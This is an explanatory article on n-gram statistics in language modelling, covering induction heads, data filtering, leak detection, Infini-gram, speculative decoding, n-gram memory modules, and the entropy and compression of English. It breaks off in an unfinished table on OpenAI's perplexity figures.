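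The transformers learned in stages. At first they gave every state the same probability. They soon switched to the frequencies of the states in the sequence, after which their loss barely improved for a long time. It then dropped sharply as they began to use bigram statistics, and their predictions came close to the best possible. By then, the attention weights showed an induction head, in which the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. A transformer with one layer never made this transition. When the next state depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer went from single-state frequencies to bigrams and then to trigrams, while networks with a single head stopped at bigrams.

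The frequency stage seems to delay learning more than it helps. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains in which the frequencies carried no useful information, the networks found the bigram solution faster and without the long plateau. Their mathematical analysis of a simplified network suggests that the final drop is sudden because the first layer gets a clear signal to look one token back only after the second layer has begun to match tokens with copies of themselves. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) applies this kind of analysis to chains in which the next token can depend on several earlier positions.

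With longer contexts, exact matches become rare, and a network that only counts them runs into the same data sparsity as an n-gram table. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that induction heads can also do a form of smoothing. Their formula compares the last few tokens with the tokens before every earlier place in the sequence, and gives each place a weight:

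weight = exp(β × number of matching tokens)

The probability of a token is the total weight of the places where it occurred, divided by the total weight of all places. If β is very large, only the best matches matter, and the formula gives raw n-gram frequencies whenever the full context has occurred before. With a moderate β, partial matches also contribute.

If the context is "black cat" and exp(β) is 10, a place with no matching token has a weight of 1, a place with one match has 10 and a place with two has 100. If the earlier text contains "white cat slept", "black dog barked" and eight places with no match, "slept" and "barked" each get a probability of 10/28, or 0.36. If one of the eight places had instead been the end of "black cat purred", "purred" would get 100/127, or 0.79. The head thus relies on the full context when it has occurred before and on partial matches when it has not,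 without a separate rule for switching.

This resembles Jelinek and Mercer's interpolation, except that the balance between long and short contexts depends on how many matches the sequence contains. Partial matches can also skip a token, as with "black dog", much like Nguyen's rules that ignore one. If a marker at the start of the sequence always gets a fixed amount of attention, it can add the same small amount to every token's count, as add-one smoothing does.

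D'Angelo and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on chains with five symbols, in which the next symbol depended on the previous two. The attention weights showed the predicted patterns. In chains where contexts ending in the same symbol had similar continuations, the transformers beat every version of fixed add-on smoothing. The transformers gave more weight to a match on the latest symbol than to a match on the symbol before it. In the example, this would favour "slept" over "barked".

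### What transformers can represent and what they learn

Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives every text the same probability as the n-gram model does. One of their designs has a single layer with n−1 heads, each of which attends to exactly one of the previous n−1 tokens. The network combines these tokens into a code for the whole context and uses it to select the matching row of the probability table. Another design has n−1 layers with one head each. In each layer, every position copies what the position before it has collected, so information moves forward one token per layer.

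The proofs require attention that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Ordinary transformers use softmax, which gives every token in the context some weight. Svete and Cotterell expect that such transformers can come close to an n-gram model, but did not prove it. Their design also saves no space, because its final vector has one entry for every possible context. For a trigram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that is 2.5 billion entries for each prediction. Because quite different designs compute the same n-gram model, checking which positions a transformer's heads attend to is not enough to tell whether it has learned one.

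A network that could represent a table of n-gram probabilities may still fail to learn it from examples. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) generated random n-gram models and trained transformers on 50,000 strings from each. In some of these models, the probabilities after one context were unrelated to those after any other. In the rest, similar contexts had similar continuations, because the probabilities came from lists of numbers representing the symbols, much like embeddings. A transformer's score is its average extra surprisal compared with the true model, so zero is perfect.

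| Source of the text | Smoothed counts | Transformer | Fixed-window network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-gram model, 12 symbols, unrelated contexts | 17 | 78 | 80 |
| 8-gram model, 256 symbols, similar contexts behave alike | 68 | 17 | 9 |

Counting easily beat the neural networks when each context had to be learned separately, but the networks won when they could apply what they learned about one context to others, which is more like natural language. The best network in the second case was a simple one with a fixed window, like the one Bengio and colleagues built in 2003, probably because its window matched the source exactly.

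### Do the findings hold for larger models?

Most of these experiments used small models and simple text. Edelman's and D'Angelo's transformers had two layers and handled at most five symbols. The bigram subnetworks come from models with up to a billion parameters. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) looks for bigram and trigram predictors in the activations of Qwen3, but it still uses artificial sequences and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. The largest models in the studies of natural text were Pythia with 12 billion parameters, in the study of learning order, and OPT with 66 billion, in the study of neurons. Llama 3.1 405B is six times as large as that OPT model.

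Whether larger models match n-gram statistics less closely depends on the test. Nguyen trained models of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the children's stories. Accuracy rose with size from 63% to 67%, but the share of top predictions that matched the best rule stayed at about 79%. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) tested Pythia models on sentences that people had also completed. The rank correlation between the models' predictions and 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 with 70 million parameters to 0.44 with 2.8 billion.

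That seems to conflict with Michaelov and colleagues' finding that larger models followed 5-grams at least as closely as smaller ones, possibly because the 2026 study took its 5-gram scores from Wikipedia, whereas Michaelov's group counted n-grams in each model's own training corpus. Training on a version of the corpus without duplicate documents also weakened the link with the Wikipedia scores, so the source of the counts matters.

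People tend to look longer at unexpected words, so researchers use a language model's surprisal to predict reading times. The strongest models have become worse at this, even though they predict text better. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the models whose probabilities were closest to n-gram probabilities also matched eye-tracking data best. They propose that simple n-gram statistics affect reading times more than the complex patterns that strong transformers learn.

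Averaging over all tokens can also hide important differences, because many tokens in English prose are easy to guess from the few before them. A model can therefore agree with n-gram rules most of the time and still differ from them on the tokens that determine whether an answer is right. Nguyen gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, which he thinks requires a grasp of concepts that his rules do not capture. The OPT, Pythia and GPT-2 models in these studies had also only been pretrained, so the results do not show how later training on instructions and problems changes the match with n-grams.

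## Where are n-gram counts still used in today's systems?

A large language model trains on trillions of tokens, and counting n-grams is one of the few practical ways to examine that much text. Developers still count n-grams to choose and search training text and to speed up generation. Some build n-gram tables into the network.

### Choosing training text

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains many menus, cookie warnings and keyword lists. To sort these pages, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained a 5-gram Kneser–Ney model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages, using KenLM, a fast library for n-gram models. They then split the pages into three equal parts by perplexity, which is low for pages that read like Wikipedia and high for keyword lists.

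To test the sorting by perplexity, the team trained English word embeddings on each third and used them to solve analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "Rome" as "France" relates to "Paris". The embeddings got 77.9% right when trained on the low-perplexity third, 74.2% on the middle third and 62.0% on the high-perplexity third. The perplexity score measures resemblance to Wikipedia rather than quality. Blog comments and specialist forums often ended up in the high-perplexity third because of their vocabulary, so the team didn't use the score to delete any text.

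Later projects do delete text this way. The pipeline in *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) drops documents above a perplexity limit, and the one in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) keeps scanned French text only if its perplexity is between 10 and 1,000. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a 5-gram filter for machine-written text in Indian languages. The filter's limit is the 80th percentile of scores on a clean sample, so it would reject a fifth of the clean text. The developers raised the limit by hand for languages where the filter rejected too much good writing.

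Other filters that need little compute compete with KenLM. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a model trained on web text chosen by perplexity scored 29.0 on a core set of benchmarks, while one trained on text chosen by a fastText classifier scored 30.2. The classifier is a simple model that learns from examples to tell good pages from ordinary ones. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) reports the opposite ranking when both methods learn from the same data, so the training examples may matter more than the type of model.

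*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) filters training data using counts of single tokens. It calculates the average log frequency of a document's tokens, which is the document's cross-entropy under a 1-gram model with the sign reversed. It also measures how much the frequencies vary within the document, and discards documents far from the typical values. A list of nouns stands out because it lacks common words like "the". Filtering 6 billion tokens took 15 minutes, compared with 216 hours of graphics processor time for a filter that used a small neural network's perplexity. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 9.2 with the counting filter, 8.2 with the neural one and 5.8 with neither. The counting filter also gave the best results with 3 billion parameters, which is still tiny by current standards.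 However, it handles rare material poorly. When Chinese text made up about 1% of an English corpus, the filter treated nearly all of it as noise.

N-gram scores seem better for detecting garbage text than for ranking ordinary text. *Institutional Books* (2026) found that, on scanned books, KenLM n-gram scores helped predict when a neural model's perplexity would be extremely high but did not otherwise track it. Filtering may also matter less than developers assume. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested several standard filters and concluded that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text.

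### Finding leaked test questions

If benchmark questions appear in the training text, a model can score well by remembering the answers. The usual check searches the training text for every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in each test question. According to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), such checks became standard practice with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Data sparsity makes n-gram models worse predictors, but it helps here. Since most long word sequences never recur, a shared run of 13 words is a good sign of copying.

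How much text a check for benchmark leaks removes depends heavily on its rules. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed every row of a web corpus that shared at least one 13-gram with a benchmark, or 0.13% of 630 million rows. *FLUX* (2026) removed only documents above a similarity threshold, or 243 of about 62 million (0.0004%). The stricter rule also removes text that didn't leak from a benchmark, such as encyclopedia passages that a benchmark quotes. To test whether leaks explained its results, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* retrained a model with 1.34 billion parameters on the cleaned corpus, and the data selection method under study still beat random selection.

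Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations, so the pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses n-gram overlap only to help shortlist passages for each test question. It also shortlists passages whose embeddings resemble the question's, and a language model then judges each pair of passage and question. The pipeline found severe contamination in about 3% of the pairs.

### Counting n-grams of any length

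For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of 5-gram counts would take up 28 terabytes. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoided the table by sorting the corpus. Their index is a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Joining the three sentences of the toy corpus gives the string "the cat sat the cat ran the dog sat", with these nine entries:

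| Row | Starting position | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | cat ran the dog sat |
| 2 | 2 | cat sat the cat ran … |
| 3 | 8 | dog sat |
| 4 | 6 | ran the dog sat |
| 5 | 9 | sat |
| 6 | 3 | sat the cat ran … |
| 7 | 4 | the cat ran the … |
| 8 | 1 | the cat sat the … |
| 9 | 7 | the dog sat |

The index stores only the starting positions, because the text itself supplies the rest. All occurrences of a phrase sit in neighbouring rows, so counting them means finding the first row and the last. "The" fills rows 7 to 9 and "the cat" rows 7 and 8, which gives P(cat | the) = 2/3, as the bigram table did. To find the first row, a program compares the phrase with the middle row, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. With 1.4 trillion rows, that takes about 41 steps. (The real index puts a separator between documents, so that no phrase runs from one into the next.)

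The index needs 7 bytes per token, about 10 terabytes for this corpus, and stays on disk. One machine built it in two days. Counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

With such an index, a model no longer needs a fixed n. The "∞-gram" model of Liu and colleagues finds the longest sequence of most recent tokens that also occurs somewhere in the corpus, and predicts the next token from what followed that sequence there. They tested it using a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The model gave the actual next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the matching sequence was at least 15 tokens long, this figure rose above 75%. The model was good at finishing words like "hippopotamus" and phrases like "born in", but poor at predicting the first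 token of a name, which usually depends on factual knowledge.

Because the model still gives some words a probability of zero, Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of its probabilities and a neural model's. They used one weight for contexts that had only one continuation in the corpus and another for the rest. The table shows perplexities on held-out text for three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

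| Neural model | Alone | Mixed, 360 billion tokens | Mixed, 1.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5.83 | 5.06 | 4.66 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 5.43 | 4.76 | 4.42 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

With counts from the larger corpus, the mixed 13-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity than the 70-billion-parameter model alone. Mixing also lowered GPT-J's perplexity from 6.51 to 5.85, even though GPT-J had trained on the same 360 billion tokens used for the counts, so the exact counts provided predictive information that the network had not learned.

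Although the mixture had lower perplexity, in early experiments it sometimes picked a completely irrelevant token that sent the text off course, so Liu and colleagues did not recommend it for generating text. The index has been more useful than the model. Michaelov and colleagues used it to get their n-gram counts, and *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index to look for leaked questions from 24 benchmarks.

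### Tracing an answer to training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, turned the index into a tool for readers. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. After a model answers, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens for matching passages:

1. Starting from each token of the answer, it finds the longest run that occurs word for word in the training data, and drops runs that lie inside longer ones.
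2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long runs with unusual words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how well their words match the conversation.

The sorted index makes the first step fast. If an answer contains "the cat ran home", this would go just before row 7 in the toy index, "the cat ran the …", with which it shares three words. Entries that begin with the same words are next to each other, so no other row can share more, and a single search finds the longest match. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the whole search took about 4.5 seconds.

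A reader can use the matches to check a claim, such as one about the Space Needle, against the web page it may have come from. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove the model learned the phrase from that page. The documents are also only moderately relevant, with the top document averaging 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3 when a language model acted as judge.

The search fails when the wording changes slightly, as leak checks do. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace was ineffective on code snippets longer than 15 tokens whose variables had been renamed, because every new name breaks the match.

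### Drafting the next tokens

A large model normally generates one token per pass through its network. But a transformer computes next-token probabilities for every position of its input at once, so it can check several proposed tokens in one pass. Speculative decoding uses this to save time. A method that takes little compute drafts the next few tokens, and the large model accepts them up to the first one it rejects.

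The draft can come from a smaller neural network or from the text so far. An n-gram lookup takes the last few tokens, searches the prompt and the output for an earlier occurrence, and proposes the tokens that followed it. An induction head does the same thing inside the network. The lookup works well when a programmer pastes in a file and asks for a small correction, since most of the answer repeats the file.

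The checking rule keeps the large model's probabilities intact. If the lookup proposes the token x, the large model accepts it with probability p(x), the probability it would have given x anyway. If it rejects x, it draws another token in proportion to the remaining probabilities. Any other token y then has an overall probability of

(1 − p(x)) × p(y) / (1 − p(x)) = p(y)

A bad draft therefore costs a little time but doesn't change the quality of the text.

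*Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the gain. If the large model accepts each draft token with probability α and a draft has k tokens, one pass produces on average

(1 − αᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − α)

tokens, including one that the large model adds itself. With five draft tokens, this is 3.7 tokens per pass for α = 0.8 but only 1.4 for α = 0.3. Since a lookup costs almost nothing, these numbers are also rough upper limits on the speed-up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual speed-up at 1.5 to 2 times for n-gram lookup and 2 to 3 times for a small draft model.

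Lookup can still be faster than trained drafters when the output repeats the prompt. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) compared it on code editing with EAGLE and EAGLE-3, which use small networks trained to draft tokens. When the output shared many n-grams with the prompt, lookup with five-token drafts achieved up to twice the speed-up of the trained drafters, but they were faster on requests with little overlap.

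*Cacheback* (2025) extends the lookup with a table of recently seen n-grams, much like the cache models of 1990. It initially fills the table with frequent n-grams from a large corpus, then drops the least recently used entries.

N-gram drafting has brought trigrams back to speech recognition. In *Model-free Speculative Decoding for Transformer-based ASR with Token Map Drafting* (2025), matching three tokens at a time gave the best speed-up. It helped only when drafts were longer than 9 tokens if the recogniser checked two candidates, or longer than 16 if it checked three. IBM's trigrams helped decide which words the recogniser chose, whereas these affect only how fast it produces them.

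### N-gram tables inside the network

Besides the usual embedding for each token, some transformers look up embeddings for runs of tokens. The Byte Latent Transformer, which works on bytes instead of word pieces, uses embeddings of byte n-grams. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory module from the Chinese company DeepSeek that extends this idea.

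Cheng and colleagues wanted a language model to look up fixed phrases in a table and compute everything else. An earlier study had tracked a model's representation of the last word in "Diana, Princess of Wales" across its layers. The word stood for the country in the first two layers, a royal title in the fourth, and Diana herself only in the sixth. The phrase means the same thing nearly every time, so the model uses six layers to compute a meaning it could have looked up. Computation is still needed for new problems, because the table has no row for their particular combinations of words.

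Engram works in four steps at each token:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a row number, picks a row for each of these n-grams in a table of embeddings. Unrelated n-grams sometimes land on the same row, so Engram uses eight functions with separate tables. Two n-grams are unlikely to collide in all eight.
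3. It compares the retrieved numbers with the network's current representation of the token, much as attention compares a key with a query. The result is a gate between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the retrieved numbers by the gate and adds them to the representation.

The gate is needed because a row is the same in every context, and its stored meaning may be wrong in some of them. Cheng and colleagues found that the gates were most open at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Unlike a table of counts, the rows contain numbers learned in training and influence the next-token probabilities only through the later layers.

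Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts networks, which contain many subnetworks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Both networks had 26.7 billion parameters and used the same computation per token, but in one of them, 5.7 billion parameters of n-gram memory replaced some of the experts.

| Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
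| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| BBH (mostly reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 |

The gain in prediction was much smaller. Loss on held-out text fell from 1.634 to 1.622 nats, a drop in perplexity from 5.12 to 5.06. Surprisingly, the memory helped reasoning more than trivia. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to assemble phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. In support, they found that layer 5 of the network with memory most resembled about layer 12 of the network without it.

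Other experiments varied the design:

- **Share of memory.** The loss was lowest with 20% to 25% of the spare parameters (those not active for a given token) in the memory. With about 60%, the advantage over a network without memory had disappeared, so lookup could not replace much of the computation.
- **Position.** In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single memory worked best at layer 2. It did worse at layer 1, where the gate has little context to go on, and also in deeper layers, which come after the network has already assembled the phrases.
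- **Length.** Adding 4-grams to a memory of fixed size made the loss slightly worse, probably because they took space from the more frequent bigrams and trigrams.
- **Switching it off.** When Cheng and colleagues disabled the memory of a trained model, it kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on a reading test, where the answer is in the context.

The last result shows where this network stored its facts, but not that a network needs a table to store them, since the network without memory scored 48.8 on TriviaQA.

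Lookup tables can also be kept in ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor. The row numbers depend only on the input tokens, so the computer can fetch the rows while the graphics processor computes the first layer. With a table of 100 billion parameters, fetching rows this way slowed generation by less than 3%.

DeepSeek has since put Engram into a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network with 552 billion parameters plus 196 billion in n-gram memory, about a quarter of the total. The memory has 48 tables, each with about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. It includes 4-grams, which Cheng and colleagues had suggested might help in a larger memory. DeepSeek changed much else in the model at the same time, so its benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of the memory.

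*NGM* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also uses hashed n-gram embeddings with a gate, and proposes a version that needs no training. The embedding tables are now large enough that researchers are working on compressing them, as in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026).

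## Is predicting text well still the right measure of a model?

Perplexity began as a measure of how hard a speech recognition task is. Frederick Jelinek, Robert Mercer, Lalit Bahl and James Baker of IBM introduced the term in a short paper in 1977. Research groups tested their recognisers on different tasks, so a low error rate could mean a good recogniser or an easy task. They usually described a task by the size of its vocabulary or by its branching factor, the average number of words that its grammar allowed next. The IBM researchers gave counterexamples showing that both measures can mislead.

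Suppose a telephone system accepts any of 1,000 names after the word "call". Its users ask for the same person 99% of the time and spread the other 1% evenly over the remaining 999 names. The branching factor, which counts the possible next words, is 1,000, but a recogniser that always guesses the popular name is wrong only 1% of the time. The entropy of the next word is 0.18 bits, or a perplexity of 1.13. Perplexity is much lower than the branching factor here because it takes the probabilities of the names into account.

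The IBM group could calculate the perplexity of the task itself for its artificial grammars. For natural text it had to use a model's probabilities, so the result depends on both the text and the model. Researchers now usually use perplexity to compare models on the same text, though they can also use it to compare texts with the same model.

### How predictable is English?

A perfect model's cross-entropy would equal the entropy of English, which Shannon put between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Any other model's cross-entropy is an upper limit on that entropy, and later researchers have tried to lower the limit.

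Shannon's readers could show which letter they thought most likely but not how sure they were. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet instead. Before each character, the subject divides all of their money among the 27 symbols, and the money on the symbol that actually comes next is multiplied by 27. If the subject had put a share q on it, their capital is now 27 × q times what it was. After n characters, starting with 1 dollar, the capital S is 27ⁿ times the product of all the shares. Taking logarithms gives

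bits per character = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ S

A subject who bets equally on all 27 symbols never gains or loses money, and the formula gives 4.75 bits, the figure for random letters. Twelve students and professors at Stanford spent an average of five hours each betting on 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, the biography that Shannon had used. The best subject scored 1.29 bits per character. If all twelve had pooled their winnings, they would have scored 1.34 bits, a rate that turns 1 dollar into about 10⁷⁷ dollars. The pool does almost as well as the best subject because it always holds at least a twelfth of that person's winnings, which adds at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits over the whole passage.

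In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney objected that the betting estimate is too high because people bet too much on unlikely outcomes. He had a small neural network play Shannon's guessing game, because a program's exact cross-entropy can be compared with the bounds its guesses imply. The exact value was 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one with only 10,000 characters of a Thomas Hardy novel, and 62% of the way with the whole novel. Mahoney assumed that a skilled human reader would be below 60%, which puts the entropy of English at about 1.1 bits or less. His network used only the last five characters, so applying its results to human readers is a long extrapolation.

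In 1992, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM trained a word trigram model on more than 500 million words and tested it on the Brown corpus (named after Brown University), a balanced sample of American prose. The result was an upper limit of 1.75 bits per character. This is higher than the betting estimate, partly because trigrams predict worse than people and the model also had to encode capitals, punctuation and the spelling of unknown words. They hoped later models would lower the limit on the same text.

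Large language models have since brought the limit down to about one bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average loss of 2.56 nats, or 3.69 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, this is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. The result depends on that ratio. Scheibner and colleagues counted about 4.8 characters per token in web text, which would make the same loss 0.77 bits per character.

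Scheibner's group found that three of their four models needed almost the same number of bits per character once they had more than 1,000 characters of context. With 100 characters, the models were within Shannon's range. Shannon had thought that the entropy settles at about that length, but the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that Shannon's data fit a curve that keeps falling towards zero. The language models' curves fall much more slowly than Hilberg's, but they have not levelled off on web text. Much of the improvement at long contexts comes from a growing share of tokens that the models can predict almost with certainty. If the entropy per character did fall to zero, the number of bits per letter in English would always depend on the length of the text.

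*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates bits per character without a language model. It counts which letter follows each frequent string and groups strings with similar continuations. This gives 0.77 bits per character for books from Project Gutenberg and 0.74 for prose written by GPT-5. Unlike the other figures, these are not upper limits and may be too low, because the counts come from the same text they describe. An unsmoothed n-gram model scored on its own training text has the same problem.

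| Estimate | Symbols | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | 27 | One biography | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King, 1978 | 27 | The same biography | About 1.3 |
| Brown and colleagues, 1992 | All printable characters | Mixed American prose | At most 1.75 |
| *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, 2026 | Tokens | English text | About 0.9 to 1.2 |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, 2026 | 27 | Project Gutenberg books | 0.77 |

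These figures are not directly comparable, because the alphabet and the text change from row to row. Reducing a text to 27 symbols removes its capitals, digits and punctuation, so the reduced text can't contain more information than the original, but it also has fewer characters to divide the bits by. The effect on bits per character depends on the text. A capital letter after a full stop is easy to predict and lowers the average, while the digits of a telephone number are hard to predict and raise it. Scheibner and colleagues also found that poems took clearly more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles.

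### From predictor to compressor

Shannon imagined twins who make identical guesses about a text, so that one could send it to the other in shortened form by sending only the corrections. Modern programs do this with arithmetic coding, which works with any model that gives probabilities.

For example, the sender and the receiver could both have the toy bigram model from the three-sentence corpus and know that every sentence starts with "the". They would use the model to divide the numbers from 0 to 1 among the possible sentences, in alphabetical order, giving each sentence a stretch as long as its probability.

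| Sentence | Stretch | Code |
|---|---|---|
| the cat ran | 0 to 1/3 | 00 |
| the cat sat | 1/3 to 2/3 | 011 |
| the dog sat | 2/3 to 1 | 11 |

Each code stands for all the binary fractions that begin with its digits, so 011 covers the numbers from 3/8 to 1/2. The sender chooses a code whose numbers all lie inside the sentence's stretch. The receiver sees that 011 falls between 0 and 2/3, where the model has placed everything that begins "the cat", and writes down "cat". The upper half of that stretch belongs to "sat", and 011 falls there, so the receiver writes down "sat" next.

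A program doesn't need to list every possible text, because it can narrow the stretch one token at a time. The code is at most two bits longer than the text's surprisal, however long the text is. The difference is noticeable here, since each sentence has a surprisal of 1.6 bits and a code of two or three bits. For a whole book, two bits are negligible, and the compressed size is practically the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Doubling the probability given to a token that occurs saves one bit.

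*High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) describes the same procedure with a large language model. For each token, the compressor gets next-token probabilities from the model and uses them to encode the actual token. To recover the text, the decompressor has to run the same model, token by token, on what it has decoded so far.

Compression programs also used n-gram counts long before neural language models. PPM, a method John Cleary and Ian Witten introduced in 1984, counts which characters follow each context and falls back on a shorter context when the next character is one it hasn't seen there before. It is in effect a character n-gram model with backoff, joined to an arithmetic coder.

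### A billion bytes of Wikipedia

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they can make one file, the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as of 3 March 2006 (Mahoney, 2006, *About the Test Data*). The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, including any model parameters. This rules out ordinary large language models. At one byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 400 times as much space as the original file.

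*tufazip* (He, 2026) reduced the file to 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder, or 0.84 bits per byte. This was the second-best result on the benchmark when it was submitted in September 2026, and the best from a program that predicts with a neural network alone. An earlier copy of the ranking lists nncp, a transformer-based program, in first place with 107,261,318 bytes. nncp took about 2.8 days to compress the file.

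Tufazip uses a transformer with 163 million parameters, which at one byte each would take up more space than the whole compressed file. It therefore ships with only a much smaller pretrained model, compressed to 4.33 megabytes. The program copies this model's two layers to fill the twelve layers of the full network, which then keeps learning from the file while compressing it. The decoder starts from the same small model and learns from the text it has already recovered, so its parameters go through exactly the same changes, and the compressed file doesn't need to include the final ones.

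The result of 0.84 bits per byte is inside Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3, but the two figures measure different kinds of text. Shannon used plain prose reduced to 27 symbols, whereas the Wikipedia file is full of markup, tables, links and formatting codes, as Mahoney noted in *Analysis of dataset in the large text compression benchmark* (2006). Some of the markup takes almost no bits to encode, since a closing tag follows from its opening tag, but numbers and web addresses take many, so no simple correction can convert one figure into the other.

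The two predictors also started with different knowledge. Shannon's reader had spoken English for a lifetime but could see only 100 letters of the text. Tufazip starts with 4.33 megabytes of knowledge and learns most of what it needs about English and Wikipedia from the file itself, so it uses extra bits at the beginning. By the end, it has learned from nearly a billion bytes. The score is a good measure of how efficiently a system learns from a fixed amount of text, but a poor estimate of the entropy of English.

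### Does every good compressor contain a predictor?

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, but programs that do the reverse, estimating next-token probabilities from the output of ordinary compressors, predict much worse than language models do. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that prediction and compression are equivalent when the compressor preserves order, meaning that sorting the texts alphabetically also sorts their codes. The codes 00, 011 and 11 in the toy example have this property.

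Let δ be the number of bits by which a predictor's cross-entropy, added up over a whole text, exceeds the entropy. The theorem has two parts:

- From any efficient predictor with excess δ, one can build an efficient order-preserving compressor with an excess of at most δ + 2 bits.
- From any efficient order-preserving compressor with excess δ, one can build an efficient predictor with an excess of at most δ.

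Arithmetic coding proves the first part. For the second, Mazor and colleagues feed random bits into the decoder. With the toy codes, consider all eight three-bit strings. The strings 000 and 001 begin with 00, so they decode to "the cat ran". Similarly, 011 decodes to "the cat sat", and 110 and 111 decode to "the dog sat". The other three strings, 010, 100 and 101, do not begin with a valid code, so each decodes to the sentence with the next larger code. Two strings therefore give "the cat ran", two give "the cat sat" and four give "the dog sat", so "cat" has a probability of 4/8 after "the".

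A code of L bits appears at the start of a random bit string with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so the text it encodes gets at least that probability. The text's surprisal is therefore at most L bits, so the new predictor is never worse than the compressor. In the toy example, the sentences get probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, compared with 1/3 each in the original model. Their average surprisal is 1.67 bits, while their average code length is 2.33 bits.

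Order makes these probabilities easy to calculate. It puts all strings that decode to a text beginning with "the cat" next to one another, when they could otherwise be scattered anywhere. A program can then find the first and last of them by binary search, much as Infini-gram finds a phrase in its sorted index.

A text could consist of a long run of digits followed by the short key from which a program generated them. If the digits look random to anyone without the key, a predictor that works from left to right can only guess them, so encoding the text with its predictions takes the full number of bits for each digit. A compressor can save nearly all of those bits by sending only the key. Mazor and colleagues proved that such a gap between prediction and compression exists whenever one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptographers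 believe that they exist.

Their theorem supports using cross-entropy to measure how well a model captures the structure of text, because prediction and order-preserving compression have the same optimum. It does not show whether a model that captures more of this structure is also more useful.

### A common measure for AI developers

Pachocki argued in November 2026 that predicting text well is generally still the right measure of a model. In his view, most of what modern AI can do comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and other methods mainly put this ability to use. He published OpenAI's measurements and proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each company would adopt common limits for its models' loss and other measurements, and would not exceed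 a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

OpenAI measures its models after pretraining on held-out code from its own codebase. The table uses the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns follow from the log-perplexity, which uses natural logarithms. The typical probability is the geometric mean, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity.

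| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|---|
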